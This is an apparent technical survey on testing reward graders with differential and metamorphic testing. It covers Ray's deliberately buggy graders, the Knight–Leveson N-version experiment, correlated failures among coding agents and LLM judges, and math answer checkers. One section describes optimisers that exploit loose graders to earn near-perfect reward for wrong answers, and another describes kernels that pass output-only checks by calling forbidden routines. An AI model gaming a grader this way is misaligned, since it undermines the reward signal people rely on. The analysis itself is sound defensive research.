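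Voting also fails when most graders skip the same check. A kernel that passes its work to a forbidden library routine produces correct outputs, so five graders that compare only outputs would outvote a sixth that inspects the library calls. Li and colleagues tested six existing graders. Of the kernels that each grader accepted and the audit could reach a verdict on, 52% to 67% failed the audit. The test set included kernels built as controls, so these shares aren't typical of kernels in general.

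McKeeman suggested ranking compilers by how often they differed from the majority, but allowed that an outvoted compiler's developers might prove the majority wrong. A vote is a reasonable way to decide which difference to examine first.

### Fixing and running again

McKeeman noted that random testing keeps finding the same bug until somebody fixes it, so it makes sense to fix the most common cause of differences before reading the rest of the list. Gulzar and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an intended change affects every output and the many resulting differences hide a real bug.

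The next run needs new mutations. A programmer who has just read that a grader scores "12 Final answer: 7" incorrectly may add a rule for exactly that pattern. Rerunning the old cases then shows only that the rule works on them.

### Ray's loose and strict graders

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) carried out most of this procedure on graders for three tasks: solving simple arithmetic problems, making tool calls, and writing short Python functions. In a tool call, the model names a tool, such as one for sending email, and supplies its arguments, all in a structured text format called JSON. For each task, Ray wrote a loose grader with deliberate bugs and a strict one without them.

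The loose graders have ordinary bugs. The mathematics grader accepts the first number anywhere in a response. The JSON grader checks that the required keys are present but ignores the tool's name and the values of its arguments. The code grader runs only the tests the solver can see, and gives credit to a program that merely prints the expected text.

Ray generated cases by mutation, labelled each one correct or incorrect, and ran the loose and strict graders on samples drawn with ten random seeds. Each sample had 200 mathematics cases, 120 of them wrong, plus 500 tool calls and 100 programs, all of them wrong. On average, the loose graders accepted 83.2% of the wrong mathematics answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none.

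Ray then added the strict graders' checks to the loose ones one at a time. The starting counts differ slightly from the ten-seed averages.

| Task | Wrong outputs | Accepted at the start | Accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 100 | 28 (final-answer marker), 28 (contradictory answers), 0 (tight numeric parsing) |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 437 | 374 (tool name), 187 (argument values), 124 (extra fields), 62 (duplicate keys), 0 (exact object) |
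| Code | 100 | 55 | 26 (return values instead of printed text), 0 (hidden tests), 0 (function name), 0 (timeout) |

This is useful to someone with limited time, since requiring a marker removed 72 of the 100 false positives in mathematics. But each check is credited only with errors that the earlier checks missed. The test for contradictory answers removed none when run second, but it might have removed many if run first. Counting removed false positives also doesn't measure the value of the timeout, which is there to stop programs that never finish.

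The counts for tool calls also suggest that the high false-positive rates depend mostly on the mixture of test cases. Ray lists eight kinds of mutation for this task, and an eighth of 500 is 62.5. The five checks removed 63, 187, 63, 62 and 62 false positives, as would be expected if four of them each eliminated one kind of mutation completely and the check on argument values eliminated three. If so, the loose grader accepted seven of the eight kinds, which gives 87.5%. A different mixture would have given a different rate for the same grader. Ray's narrow confidence intervals don't cover this, since they describe only the variation between samples from one pool.

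The zeros need similar care because Ray wrote the strict graders, the mutations and the labels. If a kind of wrong answer didn't occur to Ray, it's missing from the test cases and probably from the strict graders' checks too, so the comparison can't reveal it. Ray acknowledges this, calling the strict grader a stand-in for correctness and saying that the zero applies only to the generated cases.

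The samples of tool calls and programs also contain no correct cases, so a grader that rejected everything would have had the same false-positive rate of zero. The mathematics samples each include 80 correct answers, but Ray's headline results don't include a false-negative rate for them.

An extra test on 20 programs, written for four tasks in the style of the HumanEval benchmark, helps a little. The loose grader accepted all 16 wrong programs and the strict one rejected them all, while both accepted the four correct ones. Four correct programs is a very small sample, and even if it were random, a grader that rejects half of all correct programs would accept all four about 6% of the time.

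### Ray's test of existing graders

Ray also ran some of the cases through three graders based on open-source libraries. Here the bugs, if any, weren't Ray's own.

| Grader | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| SymPy-based grader | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | no correct cases | 0 of 80 |

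The jsonschema result shows why coverage belongs in the table. The library couldn't parse any of the 80 faulty tool calls, yet its score looks perfect because it accepted none of them. Ray interprets the result as a failure to handle the format. It doesn't show whether jsonschema would catch a wrong argument in a call it could parse.

Coverage also affects the mathematics figures. Both mathematics graders accepted all 40 correct answers, so every missing verdict was for a wrong answer. The SymPy-based grader judged only 36 of the 60 wrong answers, and Math-Verify judged 50. Math-Verify's false-positive rate is 16.7% over all the wrong answers and 20% over those it judged.

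In all ten of Math-Verify's false positives, the response states the correct value in a sentence but lacks the marker that Ray's contract requires. Ray calls this a mismatch between the responses that the two contracts accept. Which grader is wrong depends on the contract. Math-Verify made ten errors if the marker is compulsory, but if any clear statement of the right value is enough, Math-Verify was right and the SymPy-based grader, which accepted none of the ten, missed ten correct answers.

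So a strict grader can reach zero false positives by accepting fewer ways of writing an answer. In this test, the narrower grader rejected no correct answers under Ray's contract, because all 40 came in forms it could handle. It could reject many correct answers from a model that writes them differently. Ray also warns that excessive strictness can increase false negatives.

### Optimising against the loose graders

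Ray's last experiments test whether an optimiser would find the loose graders' errors. They cover mathematics and tool calls, and use a fixed pool of response templates in place of a language model. One optimiser, template search, scores a sample of templates, keeps those with high rewards, mutates them and repeats. The other is a very simple form of reinforcement learning that gives each template an adjustable probability and raises it when the template earns a reward.

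With the loose graders, final rewards were between 0.97 and 1.00, while the strict graders accepted only 15% to 18% of the same responses. With the strict graders as the reward, template search reached 0.76 in mathematics and 0.79 on tool calls, and the learning method reached 0.91 and 0.92. Ray reports that the gap between reward and correctness was then zero, which was inevitable because both numbers came from the strict grader.

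The results for the loose graders are more informative, but they don't establish Ray's claim that optimisation amplifies grader errors. A loose grader gives the same score to a correct template as to one that fools it, so optimisation favours neither. The proportion of correct responses at the end therefore depends largely on the proportion in the pool at the start. Showing amplification would require comparing the two proportions.

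Ray also counted how many queries a random search needs to find a response that fools the loose grader. Two queries were enough in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and four were enough in every trial. The figure for tool calls is about what chance predicts. If 87% of the pool fools the grader, as in the main test, two random draws both miss with probability 0.13², or 1.7%. A language model's outputs would contain far fewer such responses, so the search would take longer.

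In a further test, Ray kept the cases that the loose grader accepted and the strict one rejected, and mutated them again. After one round, the loose grader wrongly accepted every case in all three tasks. The procedure had selected for such cases, so the 100% isn't an error rate, but it shows that the errors persist when the cases are reworded. A tester can use the same loop to collect many variants of a bug before trying to fix it.

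None of this involved training a language model, and Ray presents the method as a check to run before training. Such a check can go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free grader that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong outputs but only 17% of a stronger model's. A team that compares its graders on an untrained policy's outputs should expect to repeat the comparison after training, using the trained policy's outputs.

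## How independent separately written versions are

Ray wrote both the loose and the strict graders, so the same misunderstanding of the task could affect both. Having different people, or different language models, write the versions separately usually leaves enough differences between them for testing to work, though research since the 1980s has found that it doesn't make their errors independent.

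### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the classic test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same requirements. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, reads up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results into a decision on whether to launch an interceptor. Including intermediate results, each program produces 241 outputs per input.

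The design removed several obvious sources of shared error. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to address ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. They told the students not to discuss the project and answered questions by email. They also supplied a function for comparing real numbers to limited precision, so that harmless rounding differences wouldn't count as failures. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests.

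Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's. By this measure, the programs rarely failed. Six never did, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

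To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability P that two or more programs would fail on the same input if each failed independently at its own observed rate. With n inputs, of which K made two or more programs fail, their statistic is

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The z statistic measures how many standard deviations separate the observed number of shared failures from the expected number. If the programs failed independently, we would expect about 126 shared failures in a million inputs. The programs had 1,255, which gives a z of 100.51. Any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

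Attending the same university doesn't explain the overlap. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Comparing the two programs would have found none of version 8's failures unless their wrong outputs differed. Version 22 was the worst program in the experiment, but it failed on only 36 of those inputs, so comparing it with version 8 would have exposed version 8's other 287 failures.

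Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0° and 1° differ by only 0.00015, so a comparison with limited precision can treat them as equal. Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line, where the angle at one of the points can be 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot the 180° case. This made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, each time on an input where the first also failed.

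Knight and Leveson think none of the common faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch careless one-off mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, which would leave a disproportionate number of shared faults.

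The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some proponents of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work. The original paper acknowledges that it covers only one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and that most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. But the student with the most experience of real-time systems also wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

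The same data are much more encouraging for differential testing than for voting among versions. On 92% of the inputs that made any program fail, only one program failed. No input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so comparing all their outputs would have flagged every failure that Knight and Leveson recorded.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programmers don't have to influence each other for their programs to fail together. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for a task that fail on input x. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

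P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance can't be negative, so separately written programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose a tenth of all responses contain unusual fractions, 20% of the graders people might write get those wrong, and every grader handles the rest correctly. The average error rate is 2%, so if their errors were independent, two graders would fail together on 0.04% of responses. Two separately written graders would instead fail together on 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.4%, ten times as often.

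Programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts even if no input makes most of them fail. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical distribution in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Two programs from this population fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Voting would need 17 versions to get the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough under independence. But when one of these programs fails, a second fails with it only about 3% of the time, so comparing two programs exposes the other 97% of the first program's failures.

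Eckhardt and Lee also show that if more than half of all programs fail on an input, a larger voting panel is more likely to get that input wrong.

This model assumes that all the versions come from one population. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) considers versions that people develop with deliberately different methods, an approach often called forced diversity. If method A has difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B, the probability that a version of each fails becomes

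E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

For graders built with different methods, the covariance replaces the variance, and it can be zero or even negative. Suppose a tenth of responses contain unusual fractions and another tenth contain units. 40% of graders built with method A get the fractions wrong, and 40% of those built with method B get the units wrong. The average error rate is 4% with either method. Two graders built with method A fail together on 1.6% of responses, while one of each kind never fail together. Littlewood and Miller conclude that diverse methods reduce the probability of simultaneous failure. The size of the reduction depends on how much the difficult inputs differ between the methods, which has to be measured.

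### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the Knight–Leveson specification to language models instead of students. They used 23 models through five harnesses (programs that let a model edit files and run code, such as Claude Code and Cursor). Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, giving 69 configurations. The agents received the original document word for word, 15 examples and the number-comparison function, but no hints about which algorithms to use.

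As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Of the 69 configurations, 48 did so. Twelve never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong outputs. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 survivors on a million new inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. (Their summary of the original experiment has 24 of the students' programs failing at least once, but Knight and Leveson's own table shows 21.)

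Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2). The gap was wider within each language. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 shared failures, compared with about three expected.

Among the 21 programs that failed on any input, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 programs share one failure pattern and two others share a second. The counts for each pair of languages imply that the group of 16 consists of eight Rust, four Python and four Pascal programs. The group also spans several harnesses and vendors, since in 87 of the 121 pairs the two programs were written through different harnesses.

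Most of these failures come from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred at (5,0) contains the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

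The agents are less clearly at fault for a second kind of failure, which occurs in two other conditions that involve the angle formed by three points. A program can measure the interior angle and compare it with π − ε, or measure the angle on the other side and compare it with π + ε. In exact arithmetic the two methods always agree. But the comparison function treats numbers as equal when they are close relative to their size, so a borderline angle can count as equal to the threshold under one method but not the other. Ron and colleagues call the specification ambiguous on this point, but they still count the programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro as failing because the reference program uses the interior angle.

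That reference program is a single implementation, written in Python and checked with 82 unit tests. "Failure" in this experiment means disagreement with it. If the reference program had measured angles the other way, the Gemini programs would have passed on those inputs and programs using the interior angle would have failed. A mistake that the reference shares with all 48 programs would go undetected, like the hidden common failures c in the earlier formula. The circumcircle finding doesn't depend on the reference, since anyone can check the geometry.

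Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

Much of the improvement comes from one very bad program, which produced 56% of all the failures and is almost always outvoted. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs (the group of 16 plus two programs that also fail elsewhere), and this reconstruction reproduces both the mean of 131 and the exact number of groups that never failed. When we repeat the calculation without the worst program, voting lowers the mean only from 173 to 123. So voting protects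 well against an unusually bad version but does little about the circumcircle mistake.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

The launch interceptor is a single task, and its geometry may be unusually likely to cause shared mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems instead. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages under three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and one for an unconventional solution. Each combination produced five samples per problem. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40.2% were fully correct, and the remaining 19.0% failed some of the later tests.

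For each pair of faulty solutions, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two solutions each fail 5 of 20 tests, the expected number of shared failures is 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25. On average across problems, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, 71.8% did.

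The chance calculation assumes that all tests are equally difficult, which they aren't. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this and separated edge cases from ordinary tests to reduce the problem. Some of the remaining overlap probably reflects hard tests rather than similar reasoning. This distinction matters little for anyone planning to compare or combine the programs, because uneven difficulty makes programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

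Voting gained less than half of what independence would have allowed. The share of problems solved completely rose from 0.88 for one solution to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. The paper divides the actual gain by the gain expected from independent failures, which gives 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. For groups of three, the results depended on what the versions had in common:

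| What varies | Share of the possible gain when it is the same | Share when it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helps most, while rewording the prompt hardly helps. Solutions from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair and achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, so a team that only wants the most reliable program can use the best model without voting.

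The researchers also read about 650 faulty solutions to 15 of the problems. In one problem, which asked how values on a grid connect, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same root cause, which was relying on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of its layout. Nogueira and colleagues regard this as an illusion of diversity. The variation is still useful for differential testing, because programs that implement the same misconception differently will disagree on some inputs. Similarly, the two students who forgot the 180° case wrote programs that failed on 231 and 37 inputs, so comparing the programs would have exposed the fault on 194 inputs.

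These models aren't the strongest available, and the researchers selected problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for an earlier set of models. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because each has a precise specification and one correct behaviour. Their argument seems right about errors caused by ambiguity, so graders written from looser instructions may share more errors.

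### Why testing survives shared faults

Suppose a share s of the versions that people or models might write contain a particular fault, and the tester has an input that triggers it. If the tester picks k versions at random, the comparison misses the fault when all of them have it, with probability s^k, or when none do, with probability (1 − s)^k. It therefore exposes the fault with probability

1 − s^k − (1 − s)^k

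The formula assumes that faulty versions all give the same wrong output, as they must when the output is yes or no. The table compares this with the chance that a majority vote gives the wrong output on the same input.

| Share of versions with the fault | Exposed by comparing 2 | Exposed by comparing 3 | Exposed by comparing 5 | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
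| 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 48% | 72% | 91% | 35% | 32% |
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 41% | 97% | 99% |

When 40% of versions have the fault, a majority vote among five versions is wrong 32% of the time, only slightly better than using one version. Comparing the same five versions exposes the fault 91% of the time, so someone can repair it.

The figures for a rare fault are low because usually none of the compared versions has it, so there is nothing to find. A team testing its own grader cares more about the case where that grader has the fault. The chance that at least one of the other k − 1 versions lacks it is then 1 − s^(k−1). With one other version, that chance is 95% for the rare fault and 60% for the fault in 40% of versions. For the fault in 90% of versions, it is only 10% with one other version and 34% with four.

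The circumcircle mistake appeared in 18 of the 48 programs, or 37.5%, which is close to the rate in the middle row of the table. Of all pairs of these programs, 48% include one with the mistake and one without. The share that includes both kinds is 72% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. A majority vote of three programs would still be wrong on these inputs 31% of the time.

The tester also has to run an input that triggers the fault. Only 419 inputs in a million did so here, so a program with this fault had a 92% chance of passing the 200 acceptance tests. Random testing needs about 7,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including one that triggers it. An automated comparison can easily run that many, but a tester who stops after a few hundred will probably miss a fault that more than a third of the programs have.

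The formula's result depends on where the versions come from. Suppose half of all models always make a certain mistake and the other half never do. Two versions from different models, picked at random, expose the mistake half the time, but two from the same model never expose it, however many inputs the tester runs, because s is either 0 or 1 within that model. Real models are less extreme, but graders written by the same model can still share mistakes that comparing them won't reveal.

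Engineers used disagreement between programs as a warning long before anyone tested language models. Knight and Leveson describe the wing slat and flap control on the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs run on different processors. Two programs can't form a majority, so if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a delay and the crew uses backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Neither design has to identify which program is right, but both rely on the programs not making the same mistake at the same time.

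Knight and Leveson also criticise the stronger practice of treating an output as correct whenever two versions both produce it. Two earlier experiments did this, so they could easily have missed errors that both versions shared.

### Language models as judges

Judge models have a similar problem, even though they grade responses directly rather than through separate code. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured the overlap for nine models released in 2024 and 2025 by seven companies. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the study treated their most common label as correct.

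For each pair of judges, the study computed the correlation φ between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel of k:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%.

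Ambiguous sentences, where the most common human label isn't really correct, explain at most some of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the human labellers agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes. Changing the prompt wording or the order of the labels made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective votes to 1.94.

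Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that using different models was the best source of independence in code, but they were comparing it with sampling one model repeatedly. The judge study compared only different models, some of them from the same company. Changing the model therefore appears to matter much more than changing the company.

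Shared errors are also common outside judging. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites *Correlated errors in large language models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that models agree on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Presumably this means that two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

As in the coding experiments, checking the disagreements finds most of the mistakes. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. They disagreed on the other 681, where the majority was wrong 251 times. So at least one judge dissented on 90% of the panel's wrong verdicts. But to find those errors, someone has to read more than two thirds of the items.

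Having three labels made some of the shared errors detectable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of these they split between the two wrong labels, and that disagreement would alert a tester. With a yes-or-no question, the judges would have agreed on all 51.

### Making versions more independent

The simplest change that helps much is to use a different model for each version. If several models are available, it makes sense to choose the pair whose errors overlap least on a sample of responses with known verdicts. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Graders have much higher error rates, so measuring their overlap is practical. If two graders each err on 3% of responses, a thousand labelled responses will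 contain about 30 errors from each, which is enough to see whether they mostly err on the same responses.

A tester can also force the versions to use different methods. To check whether two formulas are equal, one grader could subtract them and simplify the result, while another evaluates both at random numbers. The first may fail on expressions it can't simplify, and the second on formulas that are nearly equal at the chosen numbers. One of the methods can be slow and crude, since it only has to run during testing. For the circle conditions, a program that searched a fine grid of possible centres would not have used the formula that many agents got wrong.

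Different code doesn't help if every version starts from the same misreading of the task. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that produced two independent formal specifications and checked them against each other before programming began. Another project used three specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote them all, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent in syntax only. Two people could each write a grader's contract from the original task description. If one contract accepts 0.5 for 1/2 and the other doesn't, they have found the problem before generating any code.

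The versions should also share as few components as possible, including helper functions, worked examples, copied code and parsing libraries.

Test inputs can also be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. By the formula for effective votes, those eight responses are worth about 1.7 independent ones. A tester with 8,000 responses will therefore learn more if each answers a different prompt than if they are eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The 3/n bound on disagreement also assumes independent inputs, so it is too low when many responses come from the same prompt.

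A few test cases with known verdicts are more useful than additional versions for catching faults that nearly every version has. The students in the original experiment largely agreed on which parts of the task were hard, so it is reasonable to choose these cases by asking the people or models that write the graders which parts are hard. Three points that form an obtuse angle, with an answer worked out by hand, would have caught the circumcircle mistake even if all 48 programs had made it.

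## Checkers of final answers

Programs that check final answers are the easiest graders to test on cases with known verdicts, because a tester can rewrite thousands of reference answers without changing their value.

### Three stages at which checkers differ

Suppose the reference answer is 1/3 and a response ends with "The answer is 12/36." Extraction picks out 12/36, normalisation removes stray notation such as a trailing full stop, and the equivalence test compares the result with 1/3. Two checkers can differ at any of these stages, and their verdicts alone don't show which one.

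Extraction depends on how a model phrases its answer. One checker may look only inside a box written in LaTeX, the typesetting notation models commonly use for mathematics, while another takes the last number in the response. Three graders accepted 0%, 8.0% and 75.1% of correct answers when Xin put them inside such a box, and between 28.2% and 48.9% when the answers followed the words "The answer is". The ten Math-Verify acceptances that were errors under Ray's contract also came from extraction, since the responses stated the right value without the required marker.

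An extraction fault can distort a comparison between models because models write their answers differently. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a study of training methods for models that solve mathematics problems with images, checked its pattern-matching scorer against about 340 responses that people had read. The scorer had rated one group of trained models 19 to 30 percentage points too low because their answers were terse. In the project's previous round, the scorer had been biased in the opposite direction, so no fixed correction would have worked.

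A checker can normalise answers too little or too much. The LaTeX commands `\frac{1}{2}` and `\dfrac{1}{2}` print the same fraction at different sizes, and one grader in Xin's study accepts the first and rejects the second. A checker that deletes every comma and space avoids many such errors, but it also turns the lists "1, 23" and "12, 3" into the same string, 123.

The equivalence test is usually a string, numeric or symbolic comparison. A string comparison rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3, an example from Cai and colleagues. A numeric comparison accepts 12/36 but doesn't work directly for a formula containing x. A symbolic comparison uses an algebra program to check whether two expressions are equal, and it fails if the program can't parse one of them.

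*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The checker from the training library VERL relies mainly on string matching, while the Qwen-Math checker and Hugging Face's Math-Verify both parse LaTeX. On the hardest of four mathematics datasets, VERL's checker accepted 78% of the correct responses, the Qwen-Math checker 86% and Math-Verify 88%. VERL's checker and Math-Verify must therefore have disagreed on at least 10% of the correct responses.

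### Xin's metamorphic tests

Xin's study applies metamorphic tests to four graders. Two are configurations of Math-Verify. The default reads LaTeX, and the other reads only plain expressions such as 1/2. The third grader is a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth tries an exact string match, then a numeric comparison, then a symbolic one with the algebra library SymPy. Xin started from 4,990 reference answers and 43 kinds of rewrite, and collected 307,420 verdicts.

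These are the figures for the rewrites that preserve the meaning and fall within each grader's contract:

| Grader | Equivalent answers accepted | Coverage | Accepted, of those judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The inputs behind this 41-point spread aren't quite identical, although Xin describes them that way. The contracts exclude 2,696 rewrites for the string normaliser and 8,313 for the plain-expression configuration. If all 31,266 rewrites are counted for every grader, Xin's published figures imply acceptance rates of about 87% for the string normaliser, level with the cascade, and 42% for the plain-expression configuration. The string normaliser's lead therefore comes from leaving out sets and unreduced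 fractions, all of which it rejects. The rates for all rewrites are more relevant to a team whose problems have such answers.

The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer. It fell short only on answers where a parsing error prevented a verdict, and just over half of these were unreduced fractions. SymPy can confirm that 12/36 equals 1/3, so the code that passes expressions to it is what needs fixing. The Math-Verify configurations, by contrast, always return a verdict but often reject correct answers.

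Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's. Both configurations accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject it when a full stop or a line break follows. Xin concludes that most errors come from untidy strings rather than difficult LaTeX grammar, which would make them easy to fix.

The 93.0% depends on the mixture of rewrites, half of which were changes to whitespace and punctuation. The failure rate within that group doesn't depend on the mixture. For the LaTeX configuration it was 37.2%, about the same as the 37.5% for sets, which made up only 2% of the rewrites. Xin acknowledges that real responses don't contain the forms in these proportions. Full stops are surely more common than sets in most responses, but how much more depends on the model and its prompt.

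The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers. By the published counts, a little under half of those disagreements involved rewrites outside the plain-expression configuration's contract. Among rewrites within the contract, the two still disagreed on roughly 36%. The library's name alone therefore doesn't identify the grader behind a benchmark score, and Xin recommends also reporting the version, extraction settings and runtime.

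### Errors that the checkers share

Every rewrite is correct, so in each of those disagreements the configuration that rejected the rewrite is wrong. In an ordinary comparison, someone would have to read the disagreements to find that out.

The rewrites also expose errors on which both configurations agree. Over all 31,266 rewrites, the plain-expression configuration rejects about 58.3% and the LaTeX configuration about 20.1%. The earlier formula for two graders, d = e₁ + e₂ − 2c, gives

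c = (58.3% + 20.1% − 49.9%) / 2 ≈ 14%

The two configurations therefore wrongly reject about 4,400 rewrites together, none of which a comparison between them would reveal.

The string normaliser and the cascade are a more extreme case. They disagree on only 0.4% of the rewrites that both judge, which suggests few errors, but that figure leaves out 3,967 rewrites on which the cascade returns no verdict. Xin's counts imply that the string normaliser rejects practically all of these. If a training run gave no reward for a missing verdict, the two graders would agree more than 99% of the time while both withheld the reward from the same eighth of correct answers. Xin attributes their failures to unrelated causes, and in the code they may well be unrelated. The failures probably overlap because the cascade starts with a string match and uses its parser only when the strings differ.

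### What rewriting cannot test

Metamorphic tests assume that the answer key is correct. If the key gives 12 and the true answer is 15, every rewrite of 12 is wrong too, and a checker that passes all the tests will still reward 12. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, reports incorrect and inconsistent keys in the model's training data. To find them, one language model solved each question and another compared the solution with the key. A single attempt confirmed about 80% of the keys, and four more attempts confirmed another 8%. The remaining questions then got sixteen more attempts.

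This amounts to differential testing of the answer key, with the solver as the second implementation. The rule accepted a question if any of the solver's attempts matched the key, so a wrong key could pass if the solver made the same mistake once. The rule probably saved many hard questions with correct keys, but each extra attempt also made a wrong key more likely to pass.

A tester also has to think of the rewrites. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the reference is C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model writes n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. These are equal, but few people would think to list that rewrite. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) classified the correct responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the response, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval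 in place of an inequality. Xin's rewrites mostly vary the notation, so they would miss many of the rejections caused by ordinary language. Reading a sample of real rejections is a good way to find new kinds of rewrite.

A rewrite also can't settle what the contract should be. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference answer is π/4 and the response is 45°. They count this as correct because the question asks for an angle, but a teacher who wanted radians might not. Among Xin's graders, one always accepts scientific notation and two others never do.

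### A tolerance fault that small answers hide

A numeric comparison needs some tolerance, or it would reject 3.1416 for π. Xin's cascade uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which means that it accepts an answer a for a reference r when

|a − r| / |r| ≤ 10⁻⁴

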